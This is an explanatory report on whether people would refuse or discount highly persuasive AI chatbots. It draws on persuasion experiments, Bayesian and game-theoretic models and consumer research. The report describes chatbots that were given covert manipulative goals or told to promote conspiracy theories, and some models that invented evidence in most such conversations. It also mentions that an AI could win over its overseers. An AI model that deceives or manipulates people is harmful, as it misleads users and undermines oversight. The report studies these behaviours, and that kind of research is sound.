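# Would rational audiences refuse to engage with highly persuasive AI systems?

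## The question and the terms needed to judge it

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, now mostly chatbots built on large language models, to change what people believe, want or do. Political campaigns, charities, advertisers and fraudsters can all use it, and some researchers worry that an AI system with its own aims might win over the people who are supposed to check it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that ran from October 2025 to May 2026. A text conversation with a leading model moved people's agreement with a policy by about 13.9 points on a 100-point scale, more than elite debaters or professional canvassers did. Five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk to 1.9 points.

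Some people doubt that an AI system can remain highly persuasive once it is widely known to be so. They expect sensible people to stop talking to it, or to listen without changing their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that AI persuasion is "self-limiting", though they call the evidence for this weak so far.

If rational audiences would refuse to engage with highly persuasive AI systems, an openly persuasive chatbot is close to harmless, and regulators should focus on detecting concealment and secret profiles of individuals. If audiences would engage anyway, an openly persuasive chatbot could still influence people, and rules against concealment would not cover it.

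### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. People learn that an AI system is highly persuasive.
2. Rational people who know this refuse to talk to the system, or discount what it tells them.
3. The system can therefore persuade them only if it hides its purpose.
4. Hiding its purpose from someone requires a model of that person, which the system uses against the person's interests.

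*Refusal* means declining to enter a conversation with a persuader, or leaving one. *Discounting* means listening but giving a message less weight because of who sent it and why.

The clearest defence of the claim about rational people is Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), which is not about chatbots. Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, a writer of pseudohistory, and finding his case obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He concluded that if a false argument sounds as convincing as a true one, convincingness is no evidence either way, and the listener should keep the belief he started with. In fields where this happens, Alexander would rather not hear the argument at all (refusal). If someone insists, he will nod, agree that it makes complete sense, and not change his mind (discounting).

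*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, extends this kind of worry to machines. If AI becomes extremely persuasive without becoming equally truthful, the spread of its arguments weakens people's justification for any belief they reached through argument. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat, which happens when a person learns something that removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false.

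Other doubters rely more on experience than on logic. In *Language models are persuasive* (2025), the psychologist Tom Stafford expects that if models sacrifice accuracy to persuade, people will learn not to trust them and the models will become less persuasive. The forum post *slightly super persuasion will do* presents a sceptic's view that an operating system stays open to an exploit until someone patches it, whereas humans notice odd events, adapt and push back. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argues that our ancestors probably faced strong evolutionary pressure to resist manipulation, so strangers should not find many easy ways to manipulate us.

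### Where the argument can break

These steps do not stand or fall together. Any one of them can be false while the rest are true.

To learn to refuse a persuasive system, people have to apply its reputation to the conversation in front of them, and many seem to start from the opposite assumption. The marketing researchers Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek found, according to Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, that people were *more* willing to engage with opposing arguments from an AI, partly because they believed that an AI has no intent to persuade. People also have to notice bad experiences to learn from them. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Stafford's prediction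 could still hold, because journalists and fact-checkers can notice the inaccuracies for everyone else, but the bad reputation would then have to come from outside the conversation.

Even if people know that a system is highly persuasive, Alexander's reasoning holds only if false arguments convince as readily as true ones, and he applies it only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. A system might be highly persuasive because it has better evidence than anyone else, and a person who refused to listen would miss that evidence. The argument's conclusion is also about whom a persuader can move in fact. Because people are not always rational, proving that a rational listener would refuse to engage tells us little about who will actually refuse.

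The inference that a persuasive AI system must hide its purpose is weaker than it seems. Rational listeners may discount what an AI writes without ignoring it entirely. If other listeners move 14 points, one who gives the AI's writing half the weight, and so moves half as far, still moves about 7. The system also might not need to hide its purpose. In this argument, rational listeners are wary because they know how powerful the system is, so it would be enough to hide that power, or the fact that the speaker is a machine. A text message asking for your vote, for example, has an obvious purpose whether a person or a machine wrote it.

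The definition of "highly competent persuasion" in Barnes's essay challenges the same point. The system has to work on someone who knows that it is an AI, that it can fake videos and images, and that it may be lying or trying to manipulate them. The person talks to it for as long as they like, and the system passes if about half of such conversations leave the person trusting it above their other sources for at least the next few days. Barnes gave a 15 percent chance that this would become technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, but called this and the accompanying figures "very made-up numbers". The definition is not evidence that such a system can exist, but it does show that capable persuasion need not, by definition, involve hiding. Doubters could still reply that the person in this test has already agreed to talk, and that the system can't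 persuade someone who never starts.

A persuader can hide its purpose from people it knows nothing about, so concealment does not require modelling the target. Google DeepMind researchers routinely hid a model's purpose in nine experiments with 10,101 participants, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They gave the model a covert goal in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Doing so requires no profile of the participant. Some versions of the prompt told the model to use specific manipulative tactics, while others told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant but still kept the goal covert.

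### Persuasion, manipulation and three separate properties

This report uses *persuasion* to mean changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. Some philosophers reserve the word for fair means. Jones and Bergen (2024) give a practical reason for the broad definition in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models: people or systems told to change someone's mind tend to mix fair and unfair tactics, and there is often no clear line between the two. A true but selective list of facts, for example, is hard to classify as either.

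*Manipulation* means influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Writers usually contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence and succeeds only if they withstand the listener's scrutiny. Some definitions also require concealment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for instance, defines manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. Philosophers dispute that requirement because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, forms of manipulation such as nagging and guilt trips are easy to notice.

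An argument can go wrong by treating manipulation and persuasion as the same thing. If manipulation is hidden by definition, then it is trivially true that manipulation has to be hidden. It doesn't follow that persuasion has to be hidden, which is an empirical claim that could easily be false. The definition of manipulation therefore proves nothing about openly persuasive AI systems.

A phrase like "covert, adversarial modelling", which sums up where the argument ends, bundles together three properties that can come apart:

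- **A hidden purpose.** The target does not know what the persuader is trying to get them to believe or do.
- **A private target model.** A *target model* is the persuader's information and inferences about the particular person it is addressing. It is private when that person cannot see it.
- **An aim contrary to the target's interests.** Success would leave the target worse off.

Suppose a smoker asks a chatbot to persuade her to quit. The chatbot keeps notes, which she never sees, on what triggered each relapse, and chooses its arguments accordingly. It has a private target model but neither of the other properties, because she chose the purpose herself and wants it to succeed. A soap opera whose writers add a storyline to encourage vaccination, without telling viewers why, has a hidden purpose, but the writers know nothing about any individual viewer and mean the viewers well. A casino's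 billboard may leave its readers poorer, but its purpose is obvious and everyone who drives past sees the same message.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of belief change in manipulative conversations with language models, similarly lists hidden intent, the exploitation of vulnerabilities and the targeting of an individual as distinct features in its taxonomy. An act can count as manipulation without having all of them. Akbulut and colleagues draw a related distinction between harm in the process and harm in the outcome. A trick that fails, or that leaves the victim better off, is still harmful in its process because it bypasses the victim's judgement.

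Jones and Bergen explain that researchers can define an AI's "purpose" or "aim" by its behaviour or training. In this sense, a chatbot has a persuasive purpose if a developer rewarded it for changing minds or an operator instructed it to change them. The argument therefore doesn't need to assume that machines have intentions, which is disputed.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Most of the evidence comes from one kind of experiment. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to a conversation with a persuader or to a control group, and afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in everything except the conversation. If their final ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the persuader caused the difference.

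Suppose 200 people rate their agreement with the statement "The city should charge cars to enter the centre". Half then talk to a chatbot that argues for the charge, and the other half chat with a bot about gardening. Both groups average 48 before the conversations. Afterwards, the first group averages 60 and the second averages 50. The second group rose by 2 points without hearing any argument from the bot, perhaps because the question had made them think about the issue. The effect is therefore the difference between the groups at the end, 60 − 50 = 10 points, rather than the first group's full 12-point rise.

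Researchers often report effects in standard deviations instead. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If it is 25 in this example, the effect is 10/25 = 0.4 standard deviations. The conversion allows comparisons between studies with different scales, but the result also depends on how much answers vary within each sample. If the standard deviation were 20, the same 10 points would be an effect of 0.5.

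Now suppose that 40 of the 100 people in the persuasion group close the window before the chatbot has argued anything, and end up where they would have been without it. The 60 who stay move by 10 points as before, so the average effect over all 100 is 6 points. Both numbers are correct, but 10 is the effect on the people who listened and 6 is the effect on everyone the persuader tried to reach. A researcher who drops the 40 from the data will report 10 and hide the refusals. The 60 may also be more open-minded than the control group, which would make even the 10 unreliable.

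Real studies add refinements. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three ratings for each policy, had the control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, and used a statistical model that adjusts for each person's starting attitude, the issue, and how many conversations the person had already had. The adjustment makes the estimate more precise, but the model still compares groups rather than each person's two answers. They also report 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly the range of true effects that fits the data. The interval for the 1.9-point effect that remained after some months is 0.4 to 3.3.

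The meaning of an effect size depends on the control group. In the DeepMind experiments, control participants read information cards that also leaned towards one side. The effect therefore measures the AI's advantage over one-sided cards, which are harder to beat than casual conversation.

### Telling four responses apart

A person who meets a known persuader can refuse contact, leave early, listen but give less weight to what they hear, or listen as usual. The self-defeat argument predicts some mixture of the first three responses, each of which produces different evidence.

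To find out whether people refuse contact, researchers have to give them a real choice. They would offer some people a conversation with an AI system that those people know is highly persuasive, offer comparable people a different partner, and count how many in each group accept. The standard experiment provides almost no evidence on this. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had volunteered for paid studies, and nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI changed their views substantially, but that is little evidence of how many people would have agreed to talk to an AI they knew was highly persuasive.

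Early leaving can be measured by the length of conversations and the number of people who drop out, as long as the design lets them leave. Participants in the Hackenburg experiments could end the chat after the second turn, while Akbulut and colleagues required at least five turns. Length alone doesn't show why people left, since they may have been bored, busy or already convinced. It is more informative to compare people who know what they are dealing with and people who do not, in otherwise identical conversations.

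To detect discounting, researchers have to hold the message fixed and vary what people know about its source. If the same words move informed readers by 4 points and uninformed readers by 10, the discount is 6 points. A small shift alone doesn't prove discounting, because the argument may have been poor. Asking people to rate the argument doesn't work either, because Alexander's nodding listener would rate it highly without being persuaded.

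Listening as usual is the hardest of the four to establish because it requires showing that informed and uninformed people change their views by the same amount. The confidence interval around the difference should be narrow enough to rule out a meaningful discount. The informed group must also have taken in the information. If half of them never read the notice about who was speaking, that may be the only reason the two groups shifted equally.

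## Working out what a rational listener should do

A researcher who finds that people give an AI's message half the usual weight cannot tell whether that is too little or too much without knowing how much the message would change an ideal listener's beliefs. Probability theory gives an answer if listeners treat their own reactions as evidence. The question is then how much more likely a claim becomes when a listener finds the argument for it convincing.

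### How much being convinced should count

Suppose a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, so her starting probability, or *prior*, is 0.5. She knows that the persuader's arguments convince her 90 percent of the time when his claim is true and 30 percent of the time when it is false. Out of 200 such claims, he would convince her of 90 of the 100 true ones and 30 of the 100 false ones. So 90 of the 120 claims he convinces her of would be true, and once he has convinced her of a claim, she should put its probability at 90/120 = 0.75.

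Another persuader might convince her of 95 out of 100 true claims and 90 out of 100 false ones. Of the 185 claims that convince her, 95 are true, or about 51 percent. This persuader succeeds more often than the first with both true and false claims, but his success gives her almost no evidence that a claim is true.

Bayes' theorem states the rule in general, with the bar meaning "given that":

P(true | convinced) = P(true) × P(convinced | true) ÷ [P(true) × P(convinced | true) + P(false) × P(convinced | false)]

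The arithmetic is easier in odds. The listener multiplies her odds before the argument by the ratio of two success rates, which are how often the speaker convinces her when the claim is true and how often he does when it is false. Rates of 0.9 and 0.3 turn even odds into 3 to 1, while 0.95 and 0.90 turn them into about 1.06 to 1. Only the ratio matters, so a speaker with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 deserves as much belief, when he convinces her, as one with rates of 0.9 and 0.3.

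This exposes a gap in the argument that persuasive AI defeats itself. A listener who knows that a system is highly persuasive can predict that it will probably convince her. She can't yet tell how much to discount what it says, because that depends on how often it convinces people of false claims. A system that convinces people of true claims 95% of the time and false claims 10% of the time is also highly persuasive, and a listener it convinces should raise her probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to about 0.90.

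A failed attempt to persuade is also evidence. If the persuader who succeeds with 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones leaves her unconvinced, she should lower her probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to about 0.33, because he fails twice as often with false claims as with true ones. A listener who ignores such a persuader loses that evidence.

In practice, the hard part is finding out the rates. A listener learns them from her own experience only if she later discovers which claims were true, and on many political questions she never does.

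### Why free information never hurts an ideal reasoner

Refusal is harder to justify than discounting. A listener who discounts correctly can hear anything and give it the weight it deserves, so it is not obvious what she gains by covering her ears. The statistician I. J. Good turned this thought into a theorem in 1967: for an ideal reasoner, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. (Expected value, or expected utility, is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability.)

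In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses that seem equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so betting loses 50 cents on average and it is better not to bet. But suppose horse A has a 3/4 chance of winning if it rains, horse B has a 3/4 chance if it is sunny, and an accurate weather forecast is free. Someone who hears the forecast can bet on the favoured horse, for an average gain of 3/4 × $1 − 1/4 × $2 = 25 cents.

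The general proof compares two ways of choosing. Without the information, a person has to pick one option for all circumstances. With it, she can pick the best option for each piece of news she might receive:

Σ P(news) × [best expected utility given that news] ≥ best expected utility without news

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise the nation's total income after tax. Choosing the best tax regime for each state separately can't do worse than imposing one regime everywhere, because the government can still choose the same regime for every state. The gain is positive unless one option is best whatever the news. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions of Good's argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by the statistician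 Leonard Savage.

The theorem covers dishonest speakers. In Ahmed and Salow's example, a racing tipster need not be reliable, as long as the bettor has some opinion about how reliable he is. She learns only that the tipster said the horse would win, and she is free to ignore him. If she has the probabilities right, listening to him can still mislead her in a particular case, but she can't expect beforehand to be worse off for listening.

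The proof needs several assumptions, and a persuader can put pressure on most of them:

- The information costs nothing in money, time or missed opportunities.
- The listener always picks the option with the highest expected utility, and listening does not change what she values. A persuader who changes what she *wants* falls outside the theorem.
- Listening does not affect the facts on which her choice depends. It would if a salesman raised his price after discovering how keen she was.
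- She knows exactly what she has learned. Ahmed and Salow imagine glancing at an unmarked clock whose hand points at 53. The glance narrows the position to 52, 53 or 54. Two of the three are even, so she bets on "even" and loses, and the same thing happens at every position on the dial.
- She is certain that she will update her beliefs by Bayes' theorem.

Neth also notes that the argument fails when one person decides whether someone else should receive information. So a regulator deciding whether the public should hear from a persuasive chatbot can't settle the question by citing Good.

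### When refusal pays

Most people don't meet the last assumption on the list. Suppose a product has a 0.4 probability of being good, and buying it is worth +10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad. A person who hears nothing about the product should not buy it, because she would lose 2 on average. She then meets one of two sellers. The discerning seller convinces her 90 percent of the time when the product is good and 20 percent of the time when it is bad. The indiscriminate seller convinces her 95 percent of the time when it is good and 90 percent of the time when it is bad.

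| Seller | Average result if she buys whenever convinced | Chance that the product is good, once convinced | Average result for an ideal reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning (0.9 and 0.2) | +2.4 | 0.75 | +2.4 |
| Indiscriminate (0.95 and 0.90) | −1.6 | 0.41 | 0, less her time |

The first column of results is simple to check. Buying from the discerning seller gains the listener 0.4 × 0.9 × 10 = 3.6 on good products and loses her 0.6 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 on bad ones. With the indiscriminate seller, she gains 3.8 and loses 5.4. An ideal reasoner would listen to the indiscriminate seller and feel convinced, but she wouldn't buy, because she would work out that the product still has only a 41 percent chance of being good.

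Someone who knows that she buys whatever she finds convincing should refuse to meet the indiscriminate seller, which saves her 1.6, but she should still talk to the discerning one. Both sellers are highly persuasive when the product is good, but they differ in how persuasive they are when it is bad.

This applies even if she isn't gullible. Neth argues that because psychologists have documented many ways people fail to update properly, a rational person should allow for some chance that she will too, and that this is sometimes enough to make refusal rational. If our buyer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the indiscriminate seller will persuade her, she loses 0.16 on average by taking the meeting and can gain nothing from it.

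The harder cases are those in which listening has something to offer. In one of Neth's examples, Ann can watch the first toss of a coin with an unknown bias before she bets on the second. If the first toss lands heads, the chance of another head is 2/3. A modest bet that wins or loses $1 is then worth 33 cents on average, while a reckless bet that wins $2 or loses $10 is worth −$2. Watching helps Ann if she updates correctly and hurts her if she becomes so overconfident that she takes the reckless bet. The two possibilities balance when the chance of overconfidence is 1/7. Above that, she should look away. (Neth has the overconfident Ann jump to 90 percent certainty, at which point the two bets are exactly tied, so her overconfidence has to go slightly further for the example to work.)

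Neth applies this to manipulative people, arguing that even if everything such a person says is true, someone who suspects that she won't respond rationally may do better not to listen. This is a reasonable defence of refusal, even for a listener who has never made a mistake, but it doesn't establish a general rule. Neth proves that anyone with such doubts, under some further assumptions, will face *some* choice in which free information has negative value, though it is still worth having in others. To know which kind of choice she faces, a listener needs an idea of how often the persuader succeeds with false claims, what is at stake, and what her own weaknesses are.

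A listener can also avoid the dilemma. Ahmed and Salow defend a weaker principle than Good's, that one should make one's action depend on the true answer to a question whenever this is free. One can do that without learning the answer. A car buyer, for instance, could agree to buy only if an independent mechanic passes the car. With the payoffs above and a mechanic who passes 90 percent of good cars and 10 percent of bad ones, this arrangement is worth 3.0 on average before the mechanic's fee. If the buyer sticks to it, nothing the seller says can change the decision. People who worry about persuasive AI could similarly leave important decisions to a procedure that the AI can't influence.

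### Speakers who want something

So far, this report has assumed the persuaders' success rates without explaining them. A real persuader chooses what to say, and a rational listener who knows the persuader's goal can take it into account when interpreting the message. Economists have studied such exchanges for decades. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most models of direct communication into two classes. In one, speakers can withhold information but can't lie. In the other, which descends from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the speaker knows more than the listener and can send any signal he likes.

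Crawford and Sobel found that a speaker in this position can still communicate, but only vaguely, in effect by reporting which of several ranges the truth falls in. Suppose a builder knows how much work a roof needs on a scale from 0 to 1, and all values are equally likely. The owner wants to pay for exactly what the roof needs, and her loss grows with the square of the error. The builder would like her to pay for 0.1 more than that. She can't trust him to give an exact figure, because he would add 0.1, but she can trust him to say whether the job is small (below 0.3) or large (above 0.3). She then pays for the middle of the range he reports, which is 0.15 for a small job and 0.65 for a large one. If the roof needs 0.2, the builder would like her to pay for 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he truthfully says the job is small.

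As the builder gets greedier, the owner can rely less on what he says. In this example, once the builder wants 0.25 or more above the true need, nothing he says is credible and the owner should ignore him. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that the listener does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike, provided they settle on the most informative arrangement open to them. In this model, the listener should discount what the speaker says because of their conflict of interest, and the speaker's skill with words gives no further reason to do so.

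Speakers who can't lie face a different problem, because listeners can infer bad news from their silence. For example, phone sellers might be able to show a certified battery score from 1 to 10 or show nothing. If buyers assumed that a hidden score was average (5.5), every seller with a 6 or more would show it. Buyers would then realise that hidden scores run from 1 to 5 and average 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would show theirs too. This continues until only sellers with a 1 stay silent, and buyers know that a hidden score is a 1.

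Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when scepticism of this kind protects a decision maker. If she is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the speaker wants, she may not need a rival speaker to bring out the facts. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, adding rival speakers does not generally protect her.

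The second condition is the hard one to meet when the speaker is a chatbot with broad knowledge. The phone buyer knows that every battery has a score, so she notices when it is missing. But a person who hears ten true facts in favour of a policy may not know that an eleventh, damaging fact exists. If she knows the chatbot is arguing for one side, she can assume it has left things out, but she can't tell how damaging the omissions are.

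*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) lets the speaker choose which facts to look for, which neither of these models does. Its central example shows that open persuasion can work on perfectly rational people. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to be right, and she considers convicting an innocent person exactly as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate (which tests to run, whom to subpoena), but the law requires him to report the full outcome honestly.

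If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If his investigation reveals the whole truth, she convicts 30 percent of the time. But he can do better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that means all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant therefore has exactly a 50 percent chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict (the model assumes that she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour). She convicts 60 out of 100, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

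The judge has reasoned correctly. She convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is right 70 percent of the time. She would have been right just as often if she had refused to hear the prosecutor and acquitted everyone. The prosecutor has doubled his convictions compared with full disclosure and left her no worse off by her own standard, but the 30 additional convictions are all of innocent people.

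The judge gains nothing by listening, however, so if hearing the case took any effort, she would refuse. This is the self-defeat argument at its strongest, but the prosecutor can keep her listening by making the investigation more informative. Suppose the hearing takes enough effort that she will attend only if it raises her accuracy from 70 to 75 percent. He can redesign the investigation to incriminate 25 innocent people instead of 30. The judge is then right about 30 guilty and 45 innocent defendants, so she attends, and he still gets 55 convictions.

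Kamenica and Gentzkow explicitly assume that the sender can't distort or conceal the result once it is in, and how far their example applies to AI depends on that assumption. A laboratory that preregisters a study comes close to meeting it, but a chatbot that can invent statistics does not, and a listener who knows this should give the chatbot's reports less weight than the judge gives the prosecutor's. The example proves that a persuader can move rational people who know that it is trying to persuade them and why, but it does not show how often chatbots are in the prosecutor's position.

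### Epistemic learned helplessness

Scott Alexander's policy of nodding along without changing his mind is the discounting rule with a ratio of exactly 1, which leaves his odds unchanged. His original version of *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) begins with a friend in business who complained that he couldn't find job candidates with the basic skill of believing arguments, which meant accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even when it is unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander defends people who lack this skill. Neth's theory adds a reason to avoid an argument altogether, because someone who intends to ignore it may not manage to.

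One objection is that the ratio is seldom 1. A layperson cannot test a pseudohistorian's account of the ancient world, but most everyday claims are easier to check. A person who hears that a shop is open on Sundays, or that a medicine is cheaper elsewhere, soon finds out whether the speaker was right, and she would only lose by habitually ignoring arguments. In the purchase example, refusing a seller with rates of 0.95 and 0.10 means giving up an average gain of 3.2.

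Alexander could accept all this, since he restricts the policy to certain fields. But then he has to decide which fields, and people can get that wrong in a self-serving way, because they are tempted to conclude that arguments are worthless wherever their own views are challenged.

The policy also preserves whatever a person already believes. Someone who read the pseudohistorian first and believed him before adopting the policy would stay wrong permanently. A defender might answer that the starting belief should come from a source with a better ratio, such as the consensus of specialists who can check claims that a layperson can't. That is sensible, but the policy then depends on having such a source, and for some disputed questions there isn't one.

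A further weakness is that listeners rarely observe only that they have been convinced. Suppose a listener is convinced by the earlier persuader, with rates of 0.95 and 0.90, and looks up three of the facts he cited. If all three would check out 90 percent of the time when his claim is true and 50 percent of the time when it is false, finding that they do raises her probability that the claim is true from 0.51 to about 0.66. So even when being convinced is almost no evidence by itself, it can lead to a useful inquiry. How useful depends on whether false claims tend to come with facts that fail the check, and there is some evidence on that.

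### What being convinced by a chatbot is worth

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that come close to testing Alexander's premise on AI. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. They were then randomly assigned to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory. In all but the third experiment, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false.

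An ideal listener who knew how reliable the chatbot was would not, on average, move towards a false theory, even when the chatbot argued for it. For example, when the persuader with rates of 0.9 and 0.3 makes a false claim, he convinces the listener 30 percent of the time, which raises the probability she gives the claim to 0.75. He fails the other 70 percent of the time, which lowers it to 0.125. The average is 0.31, down from the 0.5 she started with. With the persuader whose rates are 0.95 and 0.90, the average is just under 0.50.

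The participants behaved differently:

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
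| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

These are before-and-after changes, because Costello and colleagues did not include a group that heard no argument. They relied on earlier studies in which people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs. The gap between the two randomly assigned groups, about 26 points with the first model, does not depend on assuming that beliefs would hardly have changed without an argument.

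With the first two versions of GPT-4o, arguing for the theories worked about as well as arguing against them, and chance could easily explain the differences. This is roughly what Alexander's premise would predict, but it doesn't show that the participants were irrational. They knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate, but the researchers waited until afterwards to tell those who had heard the case for a theory that the AI might have fabricated evidence. Someone who reasonably thinks a chatbot is usually accurate will be misled when it isn't. The participants were also undecided about the theories beforehand, so the results may not apply to committed believers or sceptics.

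The discounting rule needs success rates rather than average shifts, and one further result comes closer to providing them. With the first model, 16 percent of the people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points towards the chatbot's side, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for one. If a listener treats a shift of at least 40 points as the evidence, the ratio is about 2.3, which is enough to raise their probability that the chatbot is right from 0.5 to 0.70. Very large changes of mind were therefore a moderately good sign that the chatbot was right. Costello and colleagues found this pattern after the fact in their first experiment, and it appeared again in the fourth.

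How people felt about the conversation was a poor guide to whether the chatbot was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5), and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments and kept only the conversations in which the chatbot followed its instructions, people gave higher ratings to the chatbots that argued against the theories.

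Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments made more difference. It cut the rise in belief in the theories by about two-thirds and left arguments against them roughly as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from the 14.8 percent of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all. In many of these it argued against the theory, and belief across the whole group fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, the rise in belief was still 64 percent of that produced by the standard model. The exact fractions deserve some caution because the groups being compared were recruited separately and the researchers did not preregister the truthful version separately.

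GPT-5.2 behaved as if it had a similar constraint built in. When instructed to promote the theory, it tried to in only 21.4 percent of conversations, and the people who talked to it ended up believing the theory 14 points less. A rational listener should therefore discount what some systems say much more than what others say, even if all of them can be very persuasive. She would need to know which system she was talking to and what its operator had told it to do, and she can't tell either from how good its arguments are.

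Checking facts would help the listener less than she might hope. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. Costello and colleagues attribute this to *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression. If the persuader in the fact-checking example above palters, so that his three facts check out 85 percent of the time even when his claim is false, a clean check raises the listener's confidence in the claim only to about 0.53, instead of 0.66.

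People did seem more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. After they heard the case against a theory, the share who would post in its favour dropped by 23.9 percentage points. After they heard the case for one, the share rose by at most 8.8 points, depending on the model, and the rise was not statistically reliable. If their stated intentions are a guide, some listeners who don't discount an argument when forming a belief do discount it when acting on that belief, which would have been enough to protect the buyer from the indiscriminate seller.

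Participants also changed their minds quickly once they had reason to. After the first experiment, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory that the AI might have used false information, and had a second chatbot rebut its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. An ideal listener who learns that a source is worthless should return to her starting belief and go no lower, so the rebuttals must have caused part of the drop. To measure the effect of a warning alone, researchers have to give it without a rebuttal and before the persuader speaks.

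## Checking whether people notice that they are being persuaded

People can refuse or discount a persuader only if they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. The ideal listeners in models from probability theory and economics know this by assumption, but real listeners have to work it out during the conversation. Since the 1990s, consumer researchers have studied how people do this, mostly with salespeople and advertisements.

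### What people know about persuaders

Much of this research builds on Friestad and Wright's *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), which describes persuasion from the target's side. Suppose a woman is buying a used car. Her *topic knowledge* is what she knows about cars, and her *agent knowledge* is what she knows about this salesman. Her *persuasion knowledge* is what she knows about persuaders' aims and tactics, including which tactics work, which are fair and how to respond to them. The salesman also knows about cars and persuasion, and he has a model of her as his target.

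A person can have one of these kinds of knowledge without another. Someone who reads that a chatbot is highly persuasive gains agent knowledge, but she may still not realise that its friendly question about her children is a way to find out which argument will work on her.

People learn to recognise tactics through what Friestad and Wright call a *change of meaning*. A customer may think it a pleasant coincidence that a salesman comes from her home town. After several salespeople have found something in common with her, she concludes that they do it to sell things, and from then on she interprets such remarks as a sales tactic. She could also learn this from an article. Children usually take such behaviour at face value until they are about 11.

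The change requires either experience or instruction, and most people have had much less of both with chatbots than with car dealers. A chatbot's tactics may also be harder to spot, because a long, well-organised answer full of facts is what people normally want from a chatbot and doesn't look like a sales technique.

The model predicts that people will *cope* with persuasion, meaning that they will use what they know to pursue their own goals. They may misjudge whether they are being persuaded, and they may not reject persuasion when they recognise it. The consumer researchers Amna Kirmani and Margaret Campbell identified 15 coping strategies in 2004. Some are defensive, such as walking away, confronting the salesperson or bringing a friend along. Others make use of the salesperson. A customer may know that the salesperson wants to make a sale but stay because he is useful. She might test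 whether he really understands computers, tell him her budget so that he stops showing her expensive models, or simply accept his help.

This is a problem for the argument that persuasive AI defeats itself. Many people want something from a chatbot, and the model gives no reason to expect them to leave as soon as they notice that it is also persuading them.

### When a motive comes to mind

People often have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it. Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988) proposed that we judge other people by identifying what they are doing, inferring what sort of person would do it, and then correcting for the circumstances. The last step takes the most effort. In one of their experiments, participants listened to a man reading a political speech that he had been obliged to write. Participants who only listened took the obligation into account when they judged him, but those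 doing a second task at the same time did not.

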